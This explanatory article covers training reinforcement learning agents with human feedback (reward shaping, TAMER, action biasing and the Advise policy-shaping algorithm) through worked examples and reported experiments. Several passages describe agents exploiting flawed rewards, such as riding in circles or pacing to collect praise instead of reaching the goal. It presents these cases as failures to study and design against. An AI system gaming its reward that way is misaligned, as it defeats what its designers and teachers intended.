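# Training reinforcement learning agents with human feedback: policy shaping and active preference queries

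## What is human feedback for a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that scores its behaviour. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces these numbers. Human feedback is information from a person about how the agent should behave, such as a "right" or "wrong" after an action, a choice between two recorded behaviours, a demonstration, or a physical correction through the controls. Researchers have studied two ways of using it at length. In policy shaping, the agent treats a person's "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. In active preference querying, the agent chooses which behaviours to ask a person to compare. Both build on standard reinforcement learning methods.

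### The learning loop

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the example of a simulated robot arm that has to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a person. At each step the arm is in a state, a description of its situation that here includes the angles of its joints and the positions of the things around it. The arm takes an action, such as a small movement to the left, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The reward function is the rule that computes the reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

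The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. A good policy collects a large total reward over time, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count toward that total. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in state s.

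How does the agent come by these estimates? In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, it starts with guesses and corrects one of them after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the cup has arrived just short of the laptop and the arm can go around it or pass over it. The current Q-values are 2 for going around and 3 for passing over. The arm tries going around, receives a reward of −1 (a small charge for time), and reaches a state whose best action has a Q-value of 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bracket compares −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 with the old estimate of 2. The gap is 6, the agent closes half of it,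 and the new Q-value for going around is 5.

The policy changes along with the estimate. Softmax, a common scheme, makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to its Q-value. With softmax, the chance of going around rises from 27 percent to 88 percent after this single update.

If the reward function leaves out the laptop and the route over it is shorter, the same updates will eventually lead the agent to carry the coffee over the laptop, because they don't account for spills.

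### Why the reward is hard to write

Merker and colleagues score the coffee task with a weighted sum of four features: the cup's horizontal distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its horizontal distance from the person, and how upright it stays. Adding up this sum along a trajectory gives the total reward. The formula is simple, but someone has to choose the weights, and most people who could carry the cup well themselves couldn't say how many centimetres of clearance from the person are worth one degree of tilt.

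The list of features may also be wrong. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) hold that for most real tasks nobody can specify in advance every feature that might matter. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) go further, saying that for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem itself.

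Reward design can also go wrong because the agent maximises total reward. Suppose a designer gives the arm 1 point for every step on which the cup is well clear of the laptop, and 20 points for delivering it. Without discounting, a clean delivery in 15 steps earns 35 points, while hovering in a safe corner for 100 steps earns 100. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a very similar result from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated cyclist, given extra reward for progress, learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed expert practitioners designing rewards and found that they typically judged how good each action was in each state separately, although the algorithm would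 optimise the sum.

Published research contains the same kind of flaw. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded heuristics for how to drive instead of the outcomes that make a drive good. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The reviewers admit that the line between a heuristic and an outcome is partly a matter of opinion. Driving also has unusually many stakeholders, including passengers, pedestrians, regulators and manufacturers, but the coffee arm has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Human feedback is attractive because a person who cannot write the reward down can often recognise a bad trajectory on seeing one.

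### Kinds of feedback

The least demanding kind is evaluative feedback, a judgement of what the agent just did. The teacher may press a button for "right" or "wrong", or give a score on a scale. The teacher only has to be able to judge what the arm does, not control it, and Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, consider this the main advantage over demonstration. But evaluative feedback gives the agent fairly little information. If the teacher presses "wrong" after the arm moves the cup over the laptop, the agent still has to try the alternatives to find out what it should have done. Najar and Chetouani also cite experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal showing that people who have no other way to communicate with the agent tend to use praise and blame to steer what it does next, which is not how the learning algorithm uses them.

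Comparing two behaviors relies less on a person's sense of scale than scoring them does. In a preference query, a person watches two trajectories, or two segments, and says which is better. The answer is relative, so the preferred option may still be poor. For example, a person can firmly prefer a path that spills coffee on the floor to one that spills it on the laptop, but want neither.

In a demonstration, the person carries out the task by pushing the arm through the motion or steering it remotely. This gives the agent a whole sequence of good actions but takes more effort and skill. Demonstrations can still be ambiguous. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot shown one path around the laptop could explain it in other ways. Perhaps the person just likes curved paths, or happened to hold the cup upright. People also have limited attention, and Merker and colleagues describe a user who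 demonstrates a careful route around the laptop while paying little attention to how close the cup comes to the human.

An intervention is shorter. The robot acts on its own policy, and a person briefly takes control to correct it. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes this as ideally happening before an irreversible failure. The timing of the takeover shows what the person wanted to prevent, and the movement that follows suggests a remedy. The quality of that remedy depends on the operator and the machine. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, treats interventions as mixed in quality because a person steering such a complicated body remotely does not always correct it well.

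### Where feedback enters the loop

Suppose the arm passes over the laptop and the person says "wrong". The designer has to decide what that word should change.

Human feedback can change the reward. In reward shaping, the designer converts "wrong" into a number, say −4, and adds it to the environment's reward. With α = 0.5, the update then leaves the Q-value for passing over the laptop 2 lower than it would otherwise be. The update for an earlier state uses the best Q-value of the state that follows, so the penalty can also lower the Q-values of the movements that led to the laptop.

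Alternatively, the designer can adjust the Q-value itself. This treats the person's feedback as a judgement of the action's long-run value that already accounts for its consequences, rather than as a reward to be added to later ones.

Feedback can also act on the choice of action without changing the reward or the Q-values. Policy shaping does this. The agent treats "wrong" as evidence that passing over the laptop is not the best action, and becomes less likely to choose it. A cruder method, which Najar and Chetouani call decision biasing, only restricts or overrides the agent's current choice and lets it learn from the result.

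The remaining possibility is for the designer to fit a reward model to human judgements. This function predicts how a person would score behaviour, and the agent learns from its predictions. Comparisons are usually used this way, because a judgement such as "the first path was better" doesn't apply to any single action. In the coffee task, fitting the model means estimating the four weights that nobody could write down. The designer can also fit the model to demonstrations by looking for weights that would make the demonstrated path a good choice.

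The same kind of feedback can enter a reinforcement learning system at different points. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems that learn from interventions, in which a person takes over from the robot. RLIF turns the start of a takeover into a negative reward, while HIL-SERL stores the person's corrective movements alongside demonstrations and trains on both. In both systems, the takeover also immediately overrides the robot's choice of action.

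Researchers agree less on the names of these methods than on the distinctions between them. Bahrpeyma uses "reward shaping" only for adding a term to a task reward that is kept, and treats replacing that reward with a learned one as a separate method. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, use "policy shaping" both for the whole set of strategies and for the one that acts on the policy. The narrower sense is more useful because an agent can behave differently depending on whether it treats a label as reward or as evidence.

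### Who starts the exchange, and who the teacher is

Metz and colleagues distinguish proactive feedback, which a person volunteers, from reactive feedback, which a person gives in response to a query from the system. The difference affects how to interpret silence, because a person who is free to comment but does not may be content, bored or absent.

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, that any user could reward or punish at any time. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of the kind it was learning to choose and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one user supplied nearly a fifth of the total. The average reward fell over those months, but two of the most dedicated trainers gave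 less feedback even as Cobot learned to match their tastes. The researchers concluded that satisfied users stop bothering to give rewards, and that average reward was a poor measure of success in such a setting.

An agent that asks questions can look for informative cases itself instead of leaving that work to the teacher. If the coffee arm is unsure only about how far to keep from the person, it can show the teacher two paths that differ in that distance and wait for an answer. The teacher still has to notice the difference.

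Many experiments replace the person with a scripted teacher, or oracle, which is a program that usually generates feedback from a known reward or an already solved policy. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a real robot arm learned to avoid a laptop and keep a cup upright from simulated humans that had access to the correct reward and supplied demonstrations and corrections to match. Researchers can then check what the robot learned against that reward. But this setup leaves out much of the problem, because someone had to write the correct reward, and a script's feedback does not reflect the boredom and changes of mind seen in Cobot's users unless its author builds them in. Merker and colleagues used a simulated human and then ran a user study, which is the stronger design.

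### The field by date

The idea of teaching a machine as one teaches a child dates to Alan Turing in 1950, according to Najar and Chetouani. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell and colleagues, 2001) describes Cobot, an early agent that learned by reinforcement from a crowd of ordinary users. For most users Cobot learned no clear preference, but for its most devoted trainer it learned to start a favourite word game with probability 0.99. In 2006 Thomaz and Breazeal had a single human trainer teach a Q-learning agent in a virtual kitchen.

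In 2008, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's approval and acts on the prediction. In 2013, Griffith and colleagues published Advise, a method for turning "right" and "wrong" feedback into a policy. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) traces the start of policy shaping to Advise.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward learned from comparisons, Sadigh and colleagues had the machine choose which comparisons to request, and MacGlashan and colleagues used evaluative feedback to update the policy directly. Learning from comparisons later became so standard for fine-tuning language models that, as Metz and colleagues remark, many people now take "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from comparisons.

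Robotics research continued to use a wider range of human feedback. In June 2026, Deng, Gao and colleagues published *UniIntervene*, a system that does much of the intervening for the human operator. In September, *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* applied human takeovers to a robot hand with 16 degrees of freedom. In October, Lin and colleagues trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A program decided when to intervene, and a person stood by as a safety backstop. The same month, Merker and colleagues had a robot identify the parts of a task its teacher had neglected and ask about them.

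## What happens when human approval is treated as a reward?

In reward shaping with human feedback, the simplest method, the agent learns from the sum of the environment's reward and the teacher's verdict:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + H(s, a)

Here R is the environment's reward for taking action a in state s, and H is +r if the teacher approves, −r if the teacher disapproves and 0 if the teacher does nothing. The method is convenient because the learning algorithm still receives one number per step and doesn't have to change. Thomaz and Breazeal's agent in the virtual kitchen learned from such a sum. But a reinforcement learning agent adds up its rewards over time, and a person who presses a button to approve of a step doesn't usually consider the total.

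### How praise for progress leads to circles

Suppose a robot stands two steps from a goal, where the episode ends. Its teacher gives +1 for each step towards the goal and stays silent about steps away from it. The discount factor is 0.9, and for simplicity the environment gives no reward of its own. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The robot could also step forward, step back and repeat this forever. It then collects +1 on every other step, and the total is

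1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Pacing is worth almost three times as much as arriving, so an agent that maximises total reward will pace. A bonus for reaching the goal can fix this if it exceeds about 3.7 in this example, or about 49 with a discount factor of 0.99. Without discounting, no finite bonus is enough. The teacher could also subtract a point for every step away from the goal. Pacing would then earn only about 0.53, and the robot would walk to the goal.

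The simulated cyclist that rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres had this kind of reward. Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explain that it circled because it received no penalty for riding away from the goal.

Whether human teachers cause the same failure depends on whether they praise more than they punish, and most do. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

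The hill task, mountain car, is a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth between two slopes to gain enough speed to climb out. Knox and Stone modeled the feedback of each of 19 trainers, then had new agents learn from each model's predictions as if they were ordinary reward, using discount factors from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 1, the agents for all 19 models had the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, the agents for 18 did. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted approval at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were going round in circuits.

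These trainers had been teaching agents that maximized only immediate approval, so they might have taught differently if the agents had also counted future approval. A further experiment tested this with 42 people recruited online. Each trained a simulated robot in a 30-cell grid, and the robot learned using one of five discount factors. Agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents at 0.9 or 1, though the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. With only 7 to 10 people in each group, the experiment could not have detected a small difference. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

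*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), a longer account of this research, reports that most trainers at discount factors of 0.99 and 1 adapted by punishing more than they praised. One trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key worked. But this was often not enough, since half of the trainers who gave mainly negative reward still left a positive loop somewhere in the grid.

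### Extra reward that cannot create a loop

There is a way to add reward without this danger. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can safely add any reward of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the old state, s′ the new one, and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse holds too.

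In the two-step example, suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left, which gives −2 at the start, −1 in the middle and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the first step forward earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 and the second earns 0 + 1 = 1. A step back from the middle earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. Walking to the goal now earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. One round trip earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and endless round trips earn 0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = 2. Because the two totals are equal, which behaviour is better depends only on the environment's own reward.

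The equality is no accident. The extra reward along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … adds up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and −γΦ(s₁) cancel, and so does every later pair. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. Without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero. Klassen gives the same result in terms of Q-values. The extra reward changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so their ranking doesn't change.

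*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the theorem's converse, that adding a reward of any other form may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer can make further assumptions about the environment.

Human feedback does not have the form the theorem requires. A teacher who praises each step toward the goal would have to give a matching penalty for each step away from it, and the records of the 46 trainers suggest that few people do. The potential also depends only on states, while a teacher judges actions. If the coffee arm can reach the same state by two movements, the theorem requires the same bonus for both, but a teacher may well like one and dislike the other. The guarantee that Bahrpeyma describes for classical shaping also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, but a teacher's standards can rise as the agent improves.

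### TAMER: predict the approval and ignore the future

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) avoids loops by never adding feedback up over time. Knox and Stone (2008) reasoned that a person who judges an action already has its long-term consequences in mind, so the agent only needs to predict that judgment and does not have to work out what will follow from the action.

The agent learns to predict the trainer's approval by supervised learning, which means fitting a function, Ĥ(s, a), to labelled examples. Each example describes a state and an action, and the label is the trainer's feedback h, for instance +1 or −1. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent skips the update, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

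In fast tasks, it is hard to tell which action the trainer's signal refers to. In mountain car the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time a person presses a key. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) therefore spreads each signal over recent actions, giving each one credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. For mountain car, the paper assumes a delay of between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value equally likely. If the key press arrives just as a step ends, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

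With a linear model, the agent multiplies the features of each recent action by its credit c and adds them into one vector x = Σ cₜfₜ. It predicts w · x, where w is the model's list of weights, and corrects the weights by

w ← w + α (h − w · x) x

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, Ĥ(s, a), in the current state. Knox and Stone found that the agent needed no random exploration in their tasks. When the agent repeats a poor action, the trainer keeps punishing it until the action's predicted approval falls below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. This works only if the trainer knows that the alternative is better.

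In reinforcement learning terms, TAMER uses a discount factor of zero, so the pacing robot no longer gains anything by pacing. In each cell, it predicts +1 for stepping forward and 0 for stepping back, so it steps forward until it reaches the goal.

Knox and Stone point out that a model the agent uses in this way can encode a policy but not a goal, so the trainer has to micromanage. If someone blocks the usual path, a TAMER agent needs new feedback, whereas an agent that had learned where the goal was could plan a new route. That agent may also find a better route than the one its trainer had in mind.

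Hiding the end of the episode from the agent recovers some of this foresight. Reaching the goal sends the agent straight back to the start, and the approval it earns from then on still counts. In the two-step example, going to the goal again and again then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, against 5.26 for pacing. Knox and Stone trained agents this way at a discount factor of 0.99, which they report as the first success with far-sighted learning from human reward. But their algorithm recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is hard to do in a large task. When they concentrated the updates around the agent's current position, as most practical algorithms do, the excess of praise caused problems again.

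In early tests, TAMER agents learned quickly but stopped improving at a low level. In the Tetris experiment of 2008, nine people trained agents that chose where to place each falling piece from 22 features of the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. One program that learned without a person needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But after 3,000 games, a genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines per game, far more than the TAMER agents ever did. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the limit came more from the way the model was updated, and possibly from its simple linear form, than from the teaching.

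The results were closer in mountain car, where Knox and Stone compared agents trained by nineteen people with agents using Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning. The human-trained agents did better for the first five episodes. After that, a Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes performed about as well. Four of the trainers had no background in computer science, and their agents did at least as well as the others, although four people are too few to establish much.

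### Combining approval with the environment's reward

TAMER does not use the environment's reward, even when a good one exists. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried to combine the fast early learning that human feedback provides with the higher final performance that environmental reward allows. They took feedback models that people had already trained in mountain car and tested eight ways of using them to help a Sarsa(λ) agent, which received −1 from the environment at every step.

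The most successful method, now known as action biasing, adds the predicted approval to the Q-value only at the moment of choice:

a = argmax [Q(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a)]

Here w is a single number that sets the influence of the feedback, and argmax means the action for which the bracket is largest. The updates to Q use the environment's reward alone. Control sharing, which came second, hands over some of the choices completely:

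P(a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)) = p

With probability p, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and otherwise it chooses as usual. In the experiment, p started at 1, and both w and p shrank by 2 percent after every episode, so each was at about 13 percent of its initial value after 100 episodes.

Suppose the coffee arm's Q-values are 3 for passing over the laptop and 2 for going around, and the feedback model predicts −0.8 and +0.6. With w = 1, action biasing adds these predictions to the Q-values, giving 2.2 and 2.6, so the arm goes around. If the Q-value for passing over were 5, the arm would pass over despite the predicted disapproval. When control sharing uses the feedback model to choose the action, the arm goes around however large the gap in Q-values is.

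| Where the feedback model enters | Total reward over 500 episodes, compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|
| Added to the reward, with a shrinking weight | Better |
| Given to the agent as an extra input feature | Worse |
| Used to set the starting Q-values | Not consistently better |
| Added to the Q-value in both choices and updates, with a constant weight | Better |
| Its favourite action offered as an additional action | Better with one feedback model, much worse with the other |
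| Action biasing | Best of the eight |
| Control sharing | Second best |
| Turned into a potential | Little effect |

Adding approval to the reward did well here, which seems to contradict the loop argument. The shrinking weight probably explains it. Predicted approval never exceeded 1 and every step carried a penalty of 1, so once the weight fell below 1, the agent could not gain net reward by looping, however much the trainer praised it.

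The potential-based version used the highest predicted approval in each state as that state's potential. Its weak effect suggested to Knox and Stone that human feedback contains information about which action is better in a given state but little about which states are better. They also acknowledged that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

The starting Q-values mattered a good deal. Sarsa alone learned best when all its Q-values started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. With feedback added, however, the agent tried the actions that the feedback favoured, which lowered their Q-values. The actions that the trainer disliked kept their unrealistically high values and began to look attractive. Starting the Q-values at about −120 removed most of this problem, and the comparisons in the table come from those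 runs.

This evidence all comes from one task and two feedback models, one from a middling trainer and one from the best of 19. The researchers also reported each method at the best of several settings. The gap between action biasing and the weakest methods is convincing, but the order of the methods in the middle of the table may not hold for other tasks.

Letting the feedback fade also assumes that the environment's reward is correct. Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich but flawed, and the environment's reward as poor in information but flawless by definition. On that view, the person should help early and then stop. But if the reward function leaves out the laptop, the coffee arm will go around it while w is large and drift back over it as w shrinks. Action biasing with a fading weight speeds up learning from the designer's reward function but does not correct it. Griffith and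 colleagues later compared Advise with both action biasing and control sharing.

### Deep TAMER

Early TAMER agents relied on hand-picked features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network so that a person could train an agent whose only input was screen pixels. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can spin it once on its way to the pins.

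Two consecutive game images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few minutes of key presses. So the researchers trained part of the network in advance, without human feedback, on images from random play. This part, an encoder, learned to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild them. During training with a human, the agent then only had to train a small network to predict approval for each of the four possible actions from those 100 numbers.

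It also used each key press many times. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, but the agent stored all of it and retrained on stored samples every 10 steps. The delay window ran from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which was wider than in mountain car. At 20 steps per second, a single key press could apply to about 76 steps.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. For comparison, Warnell and colleagues cite deep reinforcement learning programs that trained for days and scored between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images for the same length of time, and their agents learned nothing useful.

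Bowling suits this method well. It has only four actions, and a trainer can see within seconds whether a throw was good. The environment's reward arrives rarely, which makes the game hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. The trainers' own scores come from only two games each, so they measure skill only roughly. Still, the original TAMER failed under the same conditions, which is good evidence that the new network and training procedure caused the improvement.

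The 2008 TAMER design gave recent feedback more weight because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. Deep TAMER, by contrast, never discards feedback, so praise from the first minute, when almost any throw looked promising, still influences the agent in the fifteenth. How quickly a learner should follow a changing signal is still unsettled for reward shaping in general. Bahrpeyma compared twelve families of methods in 2026, including shaping by human teachers, and found no established account of how fast the added reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

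## How does policy shaping turn "right" and "wrong" into a policy?

Reward shaping and action biasing both require someone to decide how many points a teacher's "right" is worth. In a game that gives 500 points for winning and takes away 1 point per step, for example, the teacher's labels alone don't determine that number. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with a probability. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each label as noisy evidence about whether an action is the best one available, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much the agent should believe the label.

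### From labels to probabilities

Two numbers describe the teacher. The consistency C is the probability that a label is correct about whether the action was best. The likelihood L is the probability that the teacher labels a given action. A teacher with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8 labels half of the agent's actions and is right four times out of five. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the best action and that errors occur on the way to the agent, for example through a slip of the finger. They also assume that each label refers to the action the agent has just taken. L does not appear in the formulas because the agent draws no conclusion from silence.

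Suppose the agent has received u "right" labels and v "wrong" labels for one action in one state. If the action is the best one, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the probability of these labels is proportional to C^u (1 − C)^v. If the action is not the best, it is proportional to C^v (1 − C)^u. When the agent starts out considering both cases equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

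P(best) = C^u (1 − C)^v / [C^u (1 − C)^v + C^v (1 − C)^u]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves a formula that depends only on the net count Δ = u − v:

P(best) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, one net "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94, and one net "wrong" gives 0.2. Ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones also give 0.94, because the net count is again two. A teacher who contradicts himself that often is probably not correct 80 percent of the time, but the formula keeps C fixed whatever the labels are.

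This version judges each action separately, so several actions in a state could all be best. Griffith and colleagues instead assume that the teacher has a single best action in mind for each state. The labels on the other actions then count as evidence too. The probability that action a is the best one is proportional to

C^Δₐ (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

All the actions in the state share a common factor, (1 − C) raised to the sum of every Δ. Dividing by it leaves each action with the weight

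(C / (1 − C))^Δ

and dividing each weight by their total turns them into probabilities. With C = 0.8 the ratio is 4, so every net "right" multiplies an action's weight by 4 and every net "wrong" divides it by 4. If the agent has three actions and hears a single "right" about one of them, the weights are 4, 1 and 1. The probability of the labelled action rises from 0.33 to 0.67, and each of the others falls to 0.17 although the teacher has not mentioned them.

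A teacher with C = 0.5 is guessing, so the ratio is 1 and the labels have no effect. Below 0.5, the ratio is less than 1, so a "right" label counts against the action. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) confirmed this in simulation. Once the agent had estimated its teacher's reliability, a teacher with C = 0.2 helped it about as much as one with C = 0.8.

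### Combining the labels with experience

The agent also learns from the environment's reward, and Advise needs that knowledge in the same form, as the probability that each action is best. Griffith and colleagues obtain it from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value in place of a single estimate. The agent draws one value at random from each action's distribution and notes which action comes out highest. It repeats this many times, and the share of draws that an action wins is the probability that it is best. The final policy is the product of the two sets of probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1:

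π ∝ π_R × π_F

Here π_R is the policy from the agent's own experience and π_F is the policy from the labels. Suppose the coffee arm can go around the laptop, pass over it or pause. The teacher's C is 0.8, and the arm's experience so far favours passing over the laptop.

| Action | Net labels | Weight | Policy from labels | Policy from experience | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | +2 | 16 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
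| Pass over | −1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Pause | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

Three net labels across two actions overturn the arm's preference because its own experience was not yet decisive. If that experience had put a probability of 0.99 on passing over and 0.005 on each alternative, the same labels would have left passing over at 0.74. The labels keep their weight after the teacher stops, but the agent keeps collecting experience. If the reward function leaves out the laptop, the teacher will have to keep labelling to hold the arm to the longer route.

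Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the two sets of data are conditionally independent, which means that once the true answer is known, one set gives no further information about the other. Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011) explain this condition in *Combining probabilities*, for the astronomy problem of telling stars from quasars. They illustrate it with two students who sit different exams the morning after a late rugby match. Someone who hasn't heard about the match can learn from one student's poor result to expect a poor result from the other, but someone who already knows about the match learns nothing extra. The general rule also divides the product by the prior probability, but this makes no difference when every action starts out equally likely.

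For the coffee arm, the teacher's mistakes must therefore be unrelated to whatever is misleading in the rewards. A teacher who watched the score and pressed "right" whenever it rose would break this condition, and the agent would count the same evidence twice.

Advise also treats repeated labels as independent of each other, which seems harder to defend. This assumption fits accidental errors much better than false beliefs. A teacher who wrongly believes that passing over the laptop is safe will approve of it every time. After ten such labels the weight is 4^10, or about a million, although all ten come from the same mistaken belief.

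### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. Pac-Man had a 5 by 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a 4 by 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. In both games, the agent gained 500 points for a win, and lost 500 for a loss and 1 for each step. In Pac-Man, it also gained 10 points for each pellet.

The teacher was a script. A person first marked the best action in every state, and the script turned these marks into labels at the L and C the researchers chose. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers took 10 points off the reward for all but one, so that the assumption of a single best action held. The marked actions therefore always agreed with the reward, so the experiments measure how much labels speed up learning but cannot show whether labels correct a faulty reward.

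The comparison methods were action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, each added to the same Bayesian Q-learning agent. There were four conditions:

- ideal feedback, with L = 1 and C = 1
- reduced frequency, with L = 0.1 and C = 1
- reduced consistency, with L = 1 and C = 0.55
- moderate feedback, with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8

The results below are total reward over 300 episodes relative to the agent without a teacher, on a scale set by the maximum possible reward. Zero means that the teacher made no difference, and a negative number means that the agent would have done better alone. The learning curves for these conditions average 500 runs. (The original table appears to swap the L and C values of the two reduced conditions; the names here follow the text and the learning curves.)

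| Condition and game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Ideal, Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced frequency, Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Reduced frequency, Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reduced consistency, Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| Reduced consistency, Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
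| Moderate, Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Moderate, Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight rows and never scored meaningfully below the unaided agent. Its advantage is clearest with perfect feedback. With a teacher who is right only 55 percent of the time, it gained almost nothing, which is appropriate because each net label from such a teacher multiplies an action's weight by only 1.22. It takes about seven of these labels to match one from a teacher with C = 0.8. The other methods could not adjust for how unreliable the labels were, and in Pac-Man the labels lowered their scores substantially.

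Action biasing clearly performed best in only one condition, Pac-Man with moderate feedback, where reward shaping also did slightly better than Advise. Action biasing also led in Frogger with reduced consistency, but that lead is well within the spread of the results. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing generally gives feedback too much influence, but that labels in the Pac-Man condition were frequent enough for the extra push towards the goal to help.

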